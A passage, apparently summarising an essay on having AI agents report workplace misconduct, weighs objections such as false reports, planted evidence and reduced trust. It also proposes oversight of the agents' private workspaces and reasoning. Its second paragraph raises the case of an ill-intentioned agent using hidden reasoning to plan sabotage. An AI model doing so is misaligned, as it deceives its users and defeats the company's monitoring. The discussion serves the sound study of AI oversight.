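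The proposal faces strong objections, several of which the essay raises itself. Agents may know less than employees about why something happened, and could file so many false reports that the true ones are missed. Someone could plant false evidence to ruin a colleague, or the company could sabotage the reporting channel. Employees who know that their software may report them might trust one another less. A company that already monitors its agents closely might gain little from a second source of reports.

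An agent may also need a private workspace and reasoning that its user can't see, to avoid alerting a suspect, but an ill-intentioned agent could use the same privacy to plan its own sabotage. The essay proposes letting reviewers and monitoring systems see the workspace and the reasoning, which protects the company only if those systems are honest and competent.

The essay recommends acting on such reports as little as possible while their reliability is unknown. The company would still need random investigations, because planted cases can't show how reliable the agents are about misconduct that nobody thought to plant.
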